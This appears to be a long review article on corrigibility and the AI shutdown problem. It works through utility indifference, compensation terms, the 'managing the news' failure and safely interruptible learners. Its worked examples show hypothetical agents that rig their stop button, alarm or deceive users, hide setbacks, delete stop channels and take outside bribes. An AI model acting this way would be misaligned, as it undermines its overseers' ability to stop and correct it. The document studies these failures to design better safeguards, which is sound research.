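If the two refusals meant that the agent ranked the runs equally, it would also rank the long runs with 3 and 4 facts equally, and it would not have paid for the improvement. So no complete and transitive ranking fits all three responses. Thornley commented on the post that he had tried to express something similar in his Second Theorem, the one behind the 36 pairs.

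The argument requires the agent's loss from making a swap to be small. Suppose the designers value stopping with 3 facts at 3.5, halfway between the two long runs. Either swap then gains the agent only half a fact, so it refuses any swap where the loss is greater. (Here the loss counts even after a press, unlike for the report writer.) If long runs can yield anything from 0 to 5 facts, the best single stopping value is 2.5, and the agent has to lose more than 2.5 facts by swapping to be deterred in every case. With 0 to 100 facts, it has to lose more than 50. An agent whose results can vary widely therefore has to lose more by interfering before it is deterred, and this is often the kind of agent people have most reason to want a button for.

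Under Wentworth's formulation, it can also be hard to tell the two kinds of spending apart. One commenter imagined an AI system that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such a system. The system could be doing its job or bribing the owner not to switch it off. Another commenter replied that if researchers could read the system's reasoning well enough, they could check whether it had considered the effect on the button and whether it had counted that effect as an advantage. The same doubt could arise if the fact collector sent its user the most interesting facts first, which is good service but also makes a stop request less likely. People who see only the messages cannot tell why the agent chose that order.

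### Fifty facts now or 101 later

In practice, an agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its stop button, and Thornley's Third Theorem concerns how much it will give up. He divides time into steps and considers an agent that can find 50 facts in the first step, after which people shut it down. It can instead spend the first step preventing the shutdown, finding no facts, and then find 101 facts in the second step.

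He assumes that the agent would rather find no facts in the first step and 101 in the second than 50 in the first and none in the second. He also assumes that an idle second step is worth nothing to the agent, so it values finding 50 facts and then idling before shutdown the same as finding 50 and shutting down at once. By transitivity, the agent prefers finding no facts and then 101 over finding 50 and then shutting down, so it gives up all 50 to keep running.

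The agent needs only modest patience to make this trade. If it valued a fact in the second step half as much as one in the first, it would still trade, because the 101 facts would be worth 50.5 first-step facts. If it valued facts in both steps equally, it would give up any number below 101 in the first step to get them.

The theorem still applies if designers try to fix the example by giving shutdown a value of its own. Suppose they expect the agent to find 20 facts in the second step, so they make a shutdown then worth 20. An agent that counts both steps equally is indifferent to the shutdown if it also expects to find 20. If it expects 50, it will give up anything less than 30 facts in the first step to prevent the shutdown. If it expects none, it will give up anything less than 20 to cause it.

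Training agents to be less patient would reduce these amounts, and Thornley thinks the approach has some promise. But an agent that won't accept a smaller result now for a larger one later cannot do much of the work people want done. With a patient agent, people would have to ensure that it would lose more by interfering than it could ever gain.

### Which assumption to give up

The three assumptions together are incompatible with indifference in every case, so a designer who wants that indifference has to drop one of them. Thornley proposes dropping the complete ranking, so that the agent prefers more facts when comparing runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. He compares this to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint.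 An older proposal drops menu-independence instead, by recalculating the stopping value whenever the agent's options or prospects change.

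## Recalculating the stopping value at every step: the coin and the mechanical arm

The older proposal comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report that shares its title with the later Arbital article. Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy it if it turns against people. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person first. Valuing both outcomes equally would remove that reason, but to set the matching value, people would have to know how much the AI values turning against them. Armstrong remarked that anyone who knew this would simply set that value to zero.

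Armstrong's correction works without this knowledge. It uses a chance event with two results, 0 and 1, such as a quantum measurement, where a 1 sets off the explosives with very high probability. The correction groups together all possible futures that share the same history up to the event. Within each group, it leaves the values of futures with a 0 unchanged. From the value of each future with a 1, it subtracts the group's average for a 1 and adds the group's average for a 0, so that both results have the same average value. Armstrong proved that an agent with these corrected values makes the same decisions before the event no matter how likely a 1 is.

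### A stopping value that follows the finishing value

Soares and colleagues examined a variation on this idea in their three-step model, with the user's decision to press in place of the chance event. For each action the agent can take at the first step, let F be the finishing value it expects if nobody then presses the button. Let D be the value it expects from shutting down if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives D plus a *compensation term*

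f = F − D.

The stopping value S is D + f, which equals F. The first part of f makes up for the work the agent loses by stopping, so the agent has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. The second part takes away whatever the agent stood to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

After a press, the agent acts exactly as it would if shutting down properly were its only goal (Theorem 3 in the paper). Its values also include f, but f is the same for every action the agent could take at the last step, and adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is best. The definition of D is therefore not circular, even though D depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on its values.

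Theorem 4 is about the first step, before anyone has pressed anything. If the press probability is p, the agent's total is

(1 − p)F + p(D + f) = (1 − p)F + p(D + F − D) = F.

The press probability p no longer affects the agent's score. The report writer scores 10 if it simply works and 9.5 if it sends either note, whatever the note does to the risk of a stop. The agent will not accept any loss of finishing value, however small, just to change p.

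The compensation term also deals with sabotage better than a fixed value does. With S fixed, an agent that ruined its report to provoke a stop could score almost as much as for honest work. With the compensation term, it scores 0, because its compensation is only what the ruined report would have been worth. S also changes if the agent's prospects change before it acts. It falls to 3 after the setback with the corrupt database and rises to 10 after the successful recovery, so the agent doesn't gain from more or fewer presses in either position. Soares and his co-authors note that, over a longer task, the designers need a separate bonus and penalty for every sequence of actions and observations that could come before a press.

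Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. Until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like one that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press. This may not be harmless, even though an agent with that belief would have no reason to guard its button. F is an average over only the cases in which nobody presses, and the agent can influence which cases those are.

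### A coin toss worth 5 or 10

Soares and his co-authors illustrated the problem with a coin. Finishing is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. At the first step, the agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the stop button if the coin lands tails. The agent then observes the coin and the button together.

If the agent only watches, whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on the coin. The coin lands heads in half of the cases without a press, so F is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Every case without a press is then worth 10, so F is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

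The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button, and the agent shuts down and receives compensation equal to the average finishing value over the cases without a press, which is 10. Without the press, the agent would have earned nothing from that toss.

With a fixed stopping value of 5, the arm would have been worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The compensation term doubles the agent's gain from building the arm, from 2.5 to 5, because the arm now determines how much the agent receives for stopping as well as when it stops. The agent would build the arm even if the work used up 4.9 of the 10 points it gets for heads.

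### Managing the news

The paper compares this behaviour to what evidential decision theory recommends, which is to judge an action by how well things are likely to go given that one has taken it, even if the action does nothing to make them go well. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that the theory promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent here manages the news by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly, because it counts only the cases in which the button is not pressed.

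The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose the agent can write a report that is certain to be worth 8 points, or instead take a gamble that yields 1,000 points one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1 point. If the agent also builds an arm that presses the button after every loss, the gamble scores 1,000. People would get a stopped agent and no report 999 times out of 1,000.

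Arbital describes the same fault in a simpler rule, which gives cases where the button is not pressed a fixed weight of 0.75 and cases where it is pressed a weight of 0.25, whatever the real probabilities. In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as though the chance of an impact had dropped to 25%, although the real chance is still 99%.

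The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. Suppose an arm already exists that presses the button when the coin lands heads. If the agent leaves the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on tails, and F is 0. If the agent removes the arm, F is 5, so it does. Soares and his co-authors were more concerned about people who behave like that arm. If programmers tend to stop an agent when it comes across what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to "modify the programmers to alter that tendency."

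This incentive can be stronger than it was under a fixed value. In the database example, the user who disagrees with the agent about what good work is stops it in 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The probability of a success without a press is then 0.08, and the probability of a failure without a press is 0.18, so F is 10 × 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.1. With full control of the button, the agent could raise F to 10, a gain of about 6.9 points, compared with 2.88 when the stopping value was fixed at 8.

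An agent that cannot reach its own button can get people to press it instead. According to the 2015 paper, an agent "may precommit to taking destructive actions whenever it experiences something suboptimal", so that people stop it in those cases. Suppose the user would press 30% of the time however the coin landed, and the agent arranges for something to happen after tails that makes a press 95% likely. Heads without a press has probability 0.35 and tails without a press 0.025, so F is 10 × 0.35 ÷ 0.375, or 9.33, compared with 5 if the agent watches quietly. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this objection to compensation, arguing that an agent which treats a press as impossible has a reason to terrify its user whenever it suffers a setback.

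But if the designers recalculate after the coin has landed tails, F and S are both 0 and the agent no longer gains anything by alarming the user. It has to commit itself before the coin lands, for instance by starting a program that will delete the user's files if the coin lands tails.

### Paying at the moment of the press

The trick with the arm works because the agent's compensation depends only on its first action. The coin has already landed by the time the arm moves, but the compensation does not reflect how it landed. Suppose instead that the compensation depends on everything the agent knows at the moment of the press. After tails, carrying on is worth 0, so the compensation for a press is also 0. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent will just watch if building the arm takes any effort.

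| How the stopping value is set | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 before the toss | 5 | **7.5** |
| 2015 compensation term | 5 | **10** |
| Recalculated at the press, after the toss | 5 | 5 |

The argument extends beyond coins. Suppose the agent may receive various pieces of news before a press. Let q be the probability of one piece of news, F the finishing value after it, and p the press probability after it. If a press also pays F, that piece of news adds

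q × [(1 − p)F + pF] = qF

to the agent's total. The total is the average finishing value over all the news that might come, and it doesn't depend on p. The agent can't gain by making presses more frequent, or by matching them to failures. In the database example it expects 8 whatever the user does, and the 1.6 points that control of the button was worth under a fixed value have gone.

Armstrong's 2010 rule already had this feature, since it compares only futures with the same history up to the chance event. Even so, Soares and his co-authors say that his version of the technique leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Such a gamble is easy to construct for the 2010 rule. Suppose the measurement comes out 1 with probability 99.9%, and an agent with 10 points is offered a bet on which it loses all 10 if the result is 1 and gains 1 point if it is 0. The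 correction raises the value of the losing futures to match the winning ones, so the agent values the bet at 11 points and accepts, although it will be left with only about 0.01 points on average.

### Bob's walk across London

A comment under Raemon's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), on the discussion site LessWrong, uses a story about two people to illustrate payment at the moment of the press. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge, and when he arrives he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. When the button is pressed, a device uses Bob's location to estimate how long he would take to reach each place, then adds or subtracts enough money to keep his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10.

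Say this happens at ten o'clock. Bob can expect £100 at the bridge, or £90 plus £10 from the device at the cathedral. If roadworks had already put the bridge 50 minutes away, he could expect £70 there, and the device would subtract £20 so that he could expect £70 at the cathedral too. So he can't use the button to avoid losing money to traffic. The payment doesn't change after the press, so he still earns £1 for each minute he saves on the way to the cathedral.

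The commenter thinks this fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one goal to another at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. They describe the scheme as very similar to Armstrong's idea, with a known adjustment to prevent managing the news, and wonder why people still call the problem open. The arithmetic supports their claim about the narrow problem, as long as Bob and the device agree about travel times.

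Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, had formally defined such a reward, which they call a corrective reward. Just after the switch from an old goal to a new one, the agent receives the most reward it could have expected from that point on under the old goal, minus the reward it expects under the new one. They proved that the agent acts optimally for the old goal until the switch and for the new goal afterwards.

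In one example, a robot gives out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are under age, and judging age by looks is right two-thirds of the time. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification. Humans check its decisions 1% of the time, and it loses a point if they catch a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it maximizes the sum of these scores, it gives everybody a wristband and averages 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by looks.

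A corrective reward at the switch from door to bar cancels in advance the points the robot would get for drinks. Giving everybody a wristband now averages −0.005 and going by looks averages −0.0033, so the robot goes by looks, and it still serves the people who have wristbands. The switch always comes at the same time in this example, so the example doesn't test whether the robot would try to cause it. But it does show the corrective reward removing an incentive to use the first job to gain points in the second.

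Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest having the reward cancel slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it. Where people decide whether the switch happens, this gives the agent a small stake in their decision. If the new goal is worth 6 and the corrective reward leaves 1% of that uncancelled, the agent gains 0.06 when someone presses the button.

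*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a related method for agents that can refuse a change of goal without penalty. The agent's reward for each action is the value it would expect from that action if it refused any change, plus a small constant if it chooses to accept changes. The agent should gain nothing from using the mechanical arm, because a coin toss is worth 5 to an agent that ignores the button press, with or without the arm. Carey observed that an exact tie leaves an indifferent agent's choice undefined, and the constant also breaks this tie.

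Other versions use counterfactuals, which Soares and his co-authors had suggested as a possible fix for managing the news. In one from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the reward depends on whether the event would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy, but they note that this does not let people use the event to control the agent in the actual world. In another, which Arbital credits to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, the agent calculates as if the button press had no causes. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent would misjudge the real world, where the press does have causes.

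### When the forecast is wrong

Now suppose Bob sees the police close the road to Tower Bridge. He will need 70 minutes to get there instead of 20, while the way to St Paul's is still clear. The device hasn't registered the closure. Bob can expect £100 if the button is pressed and £50 if it isn't, so he has a reason to talk Alice into pressing it or to take the transmitter from her.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. They add that if its estimates differ from the truth, the designers must apply all of their methods to the agent's estimates. They don't work out what happens if the designers use other estimates, but the calculation from the opening section covers that case. If the stopping value is set to a forecast G while the agent expects F, the agent gains d(G − F) by raising the probability of a press by d. When the forecast is 8 and the agent knows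 that the report will be worth 3, it gains 5d, so it again has the incentive that a setback created under a fixed stopping value.

It isn't enough for the forecast to be right on average. A forecaster who never learns how the database recovery went will say 8 every time. That is correct on average, and it is also the fixed equal value again, with 1.6 points to gain from controlling the button. Now give the forecaster a clue that is right 90% of the time. The forecast becomes 9.73 after a good sign and 3.08 after a bad one. An agent that knows the true result can still gain by arranging a press whenever the recovery has failed. These failures come with a good sign in 2% of all cases and with a bad sign in 18%, so control is worth

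0.02 × 9.73 + 0.18 × 3.08 = 0.75.

Nearly half of the original incentive is left. With a clue that is right 99% of the time, control is still worth about 0.10.

The agent can also widen the gap by hiding a setback. Suppose the database is corrupt and the user has a 0.3 chance of stopping the work anyway. An agent that reports the problem expects 3 whether or not it is stopped, because the forecast also falls to 3. An agent that hides it expects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5, because the forecast stays at 8. The agent therefore gains 1.5 points, without touching the button, by hiding the failure from the people who decide whether to stop it.

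Designers can close the gap by taking the forecast from the agent's own planning process at the moment of the press. In the textbook model, they can read this forecast directly. Armstrong expected an AI to be much better than people at sorting possible futures into the groups his correction needs, but he warned that delegating this to a system that is also rewriting itself and its view of the world is potentially dangerous. As a check, he proposed that people with a cruder version of the agent's values could confirm that the two sides balance, at least as finely as those people can distinguish cases.

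This check can expose a failure, but it can't prove that the balance holds. An inspector who can't tell successful recoveries from failed ones would compare an average finishing value of 8 with a stopping value of 8 and find nothing wrong. The agent, which can tell them apart, could still gain the 1.6 points.

The comment about Bob also allows for an actuary to work out the payment afterwards, with full knowledge of what happened. If Bob expects the actuary to hear about the road closure, he expects £50 whether or not he is stopped, so he no longer cares whether the button is pressed. This seems feasible for a walk across London. If people stopped a research project halfway, the actuary would have to estimate the value of work nobody did, and the agent would be indifferent only if it expected that estimate to match its own.

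### Disagreement with later selves

A perfect forecast would not resolve an objection that Arbital attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the 2015 paper's authors. An agent that makes a series of choices has to judge its future either by the compensation term it has now or by the terms it will have later.

Suppose the agent uses the term it has now. Before it opens the database, it expects 8 from finishing and values a stop at 8. If the recovery fails, it will later value both at 0 and won't care about the button. By its current values that indifference is a mistake, because a stop would still be worth 8 and carrying on would be worth nothing. It therefore has a reason to set up an arm or a timed message that will cause a stop if the recovery fails. By its current values, it gains as much from this as it would under a fixed value. It also has a reason to disable the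 recalculation. If designers only update the number as news comes in, the agent still has the incentive before the news arrives.

The alternative is to write the rule for rewarding every future stop into the agent's values from the start. The commenter suggests this for Bob, whose reward function could be a long list giving the reward for a press at each time and place. An agent with such a list already counts a stop after a failed recovery as worth 0. It agrees with its later self, so it gains nothing from the arm. The drawback, according to Arbital, is that the agent then acts as though the normal goal were its only one. Bob, for example, won't spend even a second on a route that passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral.

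Thornley notes that agents with a varying correction of this kind have preferences that depend on the menu of options, so his count of 36 pairs doesn't rule them out. For example, if carrying on would bring the fact collector to 3 facts, it values stopping with 3 as much as carrying on. If carrying on would bring it to 4, it still values stopping with 3 as much as carrying on, even though it prefers 4 facts to 3. These preferences can't all fit in a single ranking of the twelve runs.

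Whether this counts as odd depends on how one describes the outcomes. If "stopped with 3 when it could have reached 4" and "stopped with 3 when it could have reached 3" are different outcomes, the agent can rank all the outcomes consistently. It will prefer the first to the second, but it never faces that choice, because pressing the button affects only whether it stops or carries on from where it is. Thornley writes that the approach "shows some promise", and refers readers to Soares and his co-authors for its shortcomings.

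## Heavy machinery that ignores the button: what an indifferent agent neglects

An agent with a working compensation term neither gains nor loses when a stop request comes, so it also loses nothing if its stop button breaks. Soares and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that, at the start of a construction project, has to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely whenever somebody presses the stop button, but it won't use the little extra time and computing power that would take.

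### A gain of 0.01 against a loss of 1,000

Suppose the agent can write either of two versions of the software. With the first, the building is worth 100 points if nobody presses the button. If someone does, everything halts, which is worth 0 under the shutdown goal. The second version leaves out the stop command, which saves a few minutes and makes the building worth 100.01 if nobody presses the button. But if someone does, the agent shuts down while the cranes and diggers keep working, which is worth −1,000 under the shutdown goal.

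After a press, the agent receives D, the value of shutting down, plus compensation of F − D:

| Software | F | D | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | **100.01** |

The compensation for the second version cancels the loss of 1,000 and adds the extra 0.01. The agent expects 100.01 from this version however likely a button press is, so it leaves out the stop command. Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper shows more generally that the agent prefers the plan with the higher finishing value, no matter how small the advantage is or how much worse the plan makes a shutdown.

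Without the compensation term, the agent would write the obedient version as long as it gave a press a 1 in 100,000 chance. But it would also lose 100 points from a press, which would give it a strong reason to prevent one. The compensation removes both the reason to write the obedient version and the reason to prevent a press. Until a press, the agent follows only its normal goal, so it takes the extra 0.01.

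Recalculating the compensation when the button is pressed doesn't solve the problem. Bob, walking across London, would sell his map of the route to St Paul's for a penny, because the device would pay him for the extra minutes he'd need without it. An indifferent agent makes the same kind of choice each time it adds hardware, starts a new process or rewrites its own code.

### Spare parts

The construction agent neglects its button because maintenance takes effort. It may also gain by dismantling the button if, as Carey suggested, it has another use for the parts.

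For example, the report writer's stop channel might be a small program that checks for messages from the user. Deleting it frees some memory, which raises the value of the report from 10 to 10.01. With the compensation term, the agent's total is F, so it deletes the program. The agent is indifferent to being stopped and would have deleted a spelling checker for the same gain.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same sensitivity when he simulated an agent that had a compensation term and could press or disable its own button. If either action lowered the agent's output for that step by 1%, it left the button alone. If they raised output by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button. If they didn't change output, the agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone.

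The balance also gives the agent no reason to avoid pressing its button by accident. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a post on LessWrong, describes an indifferent AI that makes no serious effort to press the button but won't avoid standing on it if someone leaves it on the floor.

Holtman was more optimistic than Carey that an agent would lose something by disabling its button, because designers can choose how the button works. In his example, a control centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and people stop the agent by withholding the messages. If the agent scraps the receiver for parts, the messages no longer arrive and it shuts down. To keep running without permission, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key, and either would use resources it could put into its work. Discouraging the agent from disabling the button is the right aim,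 since Holtman considers silent disabling more dangerous than an unwanted press. But the protection lasts only while the agent would gain less from disabling the button than it would lose in resources.

### Payment from outside

Other people can supply that gain. Suppose a company will lose a contract if the user abandons the report. The company offers the agent useful figures in return for a note that reassures the user. Writing the note lowers the report's value from 10 to 9.5, but the figures add 0.6. The total is 10.1, so the agent accepts.

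A rival that wants the report abandoned can do the same. If it offers figures worth 0.7 in exchange for an alarming note, the agent's total is 10.2, so the agent sends that note instead. The alarming note makes a stop 80% likely, so the agent will probably never use the figures. Their full value still counts toward the total, because if the button is pressed, the compensation term gives the agent what the improved report would have been worth.

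An agent with a fixed stopping value of 4 strongly prefers not to be stopped, so it would send the alarming note only in exchange for figures worth more than 19.25 points. The balanced agent has no preference of its own about the button, so a bribe only has to outweigh the effort of sending a note. It will send either note for anything worth more than half a point.

Many outsiders could have a reason to pay. Some benefit from an agent's work and want it to keep running, some are harmed by it and want it stopped, and others may have bet on the outcome. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent that plans as though nothing it does can affect the button, but concedes that bets with outsiders might still give the agent an incentive to manipulate the button.

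A rule against changing the press probability would be impractical, because almost everything the agent does changes it. Even good work makes a stop request less likely. A rule against trying to change it would miss the agent that sends the note, because that agent is trying to get the figures and affects the user only in exchange for them.

An outsider can also bribe the agent to give up its indifference. Holtman simulated a "Bribal Cat" that offers free cars to an agent running a car factory if the agent deletes its compensation term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began lobbying people to delay pressing the button. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the scoring rule. Each car was worth 2 points, so the agent now refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006.

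Raising the penalty further creates other problems. Holtman warns that the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its scoring rule from remote dangers such as giant meteorites. It also becomes easy to blackmail. If someone threatens to alter the rule unless the agent hands over two cars, it loses 4 points by handing them over, or 10,000 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. It should therefore give in if it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is more than about 1 in 2,500. A comment under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* adds that no finite penalty is enough if there is no limit to what a briber can offer.

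These cases do not restore the original incentive, because without a bribe or other side benefit, the balanced agent still leaves the user alone. But people who rely on the balance also have to know who else is dealing with the agent.

### When indifference does lead to obedience

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked out conditions under which an indifferent agent does what people need. In their model, the agent acts, a person asks it to stop or stays silent, and the agent decides whether to obey. The model separates that decision from whether the agent and everything it has built shut down, so the construction agent might obey and still leave its cranes running.

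They proved that indifference leads to obedience if four conditions hold:

1. If the agent takes the first step that would be best if no stop request came, the person remains *vigilant*. This means that they ask for a stop whenever they expect carrying on to be worse for them than stopping.
2. After any such step, the agent can still shut down completely, along with any other agents it has built.
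3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the person asks it to stop and some chance that they don't.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down would not leave the person below a neutral level of well-being on average.

With a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the agent then obeys every request that actually comes.

The first two conditions matter most. They require that the agent's best plan for its ordinary work happens to leave the person well informed and the button working. The construction project breaks the second condition, because the plan worth 0.01 more leaves no way to stop the machines. Deleting the stop channel breaks it too. A reassuring note can break the first by hiding from the user that the work is going badly.

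The fourth condition is needed because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network, which might be dangerous to switch off directly.

They also examined *causal indifference*, in which the agent calculates as if the button press had no causes. It scores a plan by adding the plan's value if no shutdown request comes and its shutdown value if one does. On the building site, the obedient software scores 100 + 0 = 100 and the other software scores 100.01 − 1,000 = −899.99, so the agent writes the stop command. It still has no reason to influence the user, because the probability of a press isn't part of the sum.

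The second condition is then much weaker, because it requires only that some plan keep shutdown possible, while ordinary indifference requires this of every plan that is best for the normal goal.

The drawback is that the agent ignores how likely a request really is. It would reject a plan that gains 10 points without a request and loses 11 with one, even if the chance of a request were 1 in 1,000. Armstrong's original rule has a similar trade-off. It leads to bad gambles, but Soares and his co-authors say that it also avoids the failure on the building site. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, wrote that a solution without this kind of reasoning would be better but was unsure whether one exists.

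In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, neither form of indifference is enough. A person is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue. If the agent leaves them alone, they ask it to stop exactly when they want it to. If the agent manipulates them, they may not ask even when they want it to stop. Manipulating them also earns the agent a bonus under its normal goal, and this bonus can be arbitrarily small.

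Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person to get the bonus, and then do exactly what the person says. But in some cases the person never gives the order they would have wanted to give. The person's average outcome is −¼, which is worse than if the agent had shut down. Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working, but no reason to keep the person who operates it well informed.

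### Leaving the button alone and keeping it working

An agent with no incentive to influence a stop request may also have no incentive to keep such requests possible. In the 2015 paper's informal description, a corrigible agent should tolerate correction, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least tell its programmers about the damage, and preserve their ability to shut it down as it builds new systems. Thorstad sets repair and preservation aside as further requirements beyond not resisting shutdown. That is reasonable because he is asking whether agents would resist, but an agent can meet his requirements while its button wears out.

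Suppose the button has a 1% chance of failing each month, and the agent neither tampers with it nor repairs it. After five years, the chance that the button still works is about 55%.

Keeping the button working is also different from keeping the press probability constant. A commenter on Thornley's theorems pointed out that an agent could replace people with a random number generator. If the user would have stopped the report writer 30% of the time, a device that stops it at random 30% of the time leaves p at 0.3. The balanced agent's total stays at 10, but the user has lost control because the stop no longer depends on their decision, and that link is what people want to preserve. Thornley agreed that agents should not hold the probability constant in every situation.

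An incentive to maintain the button is also not enough by itself. An agent with a stopping value of 4 might keep its stop channel in perfect condition and still send the reassuring note so that the user never presses the button. People need the agent both to keep the channel open and to leave them free to decide whether to use it.

Holtman added a sixth condition, maintenance, which says that the scoring rule should give the agent a reason to maintain the sensors and equipment it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. To meet it, he subtracted 10,000 points from the normal goal whenever the value of a shutdown would fall below a set minimum. On the building site, leaving out the stop command would then lower F from 100.01 to −9,899.99. The compensation term copies F, so the agent loses these points whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore writes the stop command and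 still has no reason to influence the user.

Commenters on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* disagreed about whether this works. One doubted Holtman's proofs, arguing that an agent that acts as though it will pursue its normal goal indefinitely has no reason to make its successors stoppable. Another replied that the agent is indeed indifferent with the compensation term alone, but that the extra penalty changes its choice, as Holtman's simulation shows. The arithmetic for the building site supports the reply, as long as the penalty covers those machines.

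The penalty also has to be the right size. Soares and his co-authors asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its ability to shut down. They rejected "at all costs" because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop. A penalty of 10,000 has a milder version of the same effect, because the agent would give up as much as 0.1 points of work to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of a failed shutdown.

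Designers must also define a successful shutdown. If the machines on a building site stop the instant someone presses the button, they may endanger people nearby. But if the agent first has to take down whatever it has started to build, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days after the request.

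## Interruptible learners and a simulated car factory: where the balance holds, and on what conditions

The agents so far could all foresee a stop request and work out its effect on their score. Many systems instead learn by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning, and gradually favour actions that have led to high rewards. Nobody gives such a learner a stopping value, but it can still learn to avoid people if they stop it often enough.

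### A robot that people carry in from the rain

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, somebody has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

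They first redefined interruption. If a person picks the robot up, the robot learns that going outside sometimes ends indoors with no reward. To avoid this, their scheme has the stop signal take over the robot's choice of action. The robot then follows a fixed routine for a while, such as standing still, and the learning program processes the routine as if the robot had chosen it.

What the robot learns from this depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, they correct the estimate for the action just taken, using the reward received plus a discounted value for what comes next. For that discounted value, Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses that of the action the robot actually takes next.

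One of the paper's proofs uses a small world that we can picture as two rooms. A robot earns 0.9 per step for staying in the first room and 1 for moving to the second. Working in the second room also earns it 1 per step, but at least half the time people interrupt it there and force an action that earns 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, so a robot that always earns 1 has a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

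Suppose both learners start with the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the second room, the normal action is worth 2 and the forced one is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now the robot moves to the second room and somebody interrupts it:

- The Q-learner adjusts its estimate for moving towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.
- The Sarsa learner adjusts its estimate for moving towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

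With enough interruptions, Sarsa values the route through the second room at less than 1.75, while staying in the first room forever is worth 1.8. The Sarsa learner therefore stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it, but the Q-learner keeps moving.

The Q-learner's update rule credits an interrupted step with what carrying on would have been worth, so designers don't have to add this equality by hand, as they do elsewhere. Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa by changing one term, so that after an interruption "Safe Sarsa" uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the forced one. They proved that both Q-learning and Safe Sarsa end up behaving as well as if nobody had interrupted them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports the same division among agents whose actions something else can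 override, in which some ignore the changes and others adapt to avoid those that reduce their reward.

The proofs assume that the world is finite, that the robot can get from any situation to any other, and that it never stops trying every action in every situation. If people always stopped the robot at the door, it would never find out what is outside, so it must ignore some presses of the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that the proof allows, it would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, though designers can choose a schedule with a lower rate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly.

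A more basic limit is that these learners don't foresee interruptions at all. As *Corrigibility Transformation* notes, the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals, so it doesn't suit an agent that can read about its own button. Not foreseeing interruptions is also a drawback when people plan to pause the agent at two o'clock every night and want it to leave its work in a safe state first. Orseau and Armstrong thought this case might need "a completely different solution".

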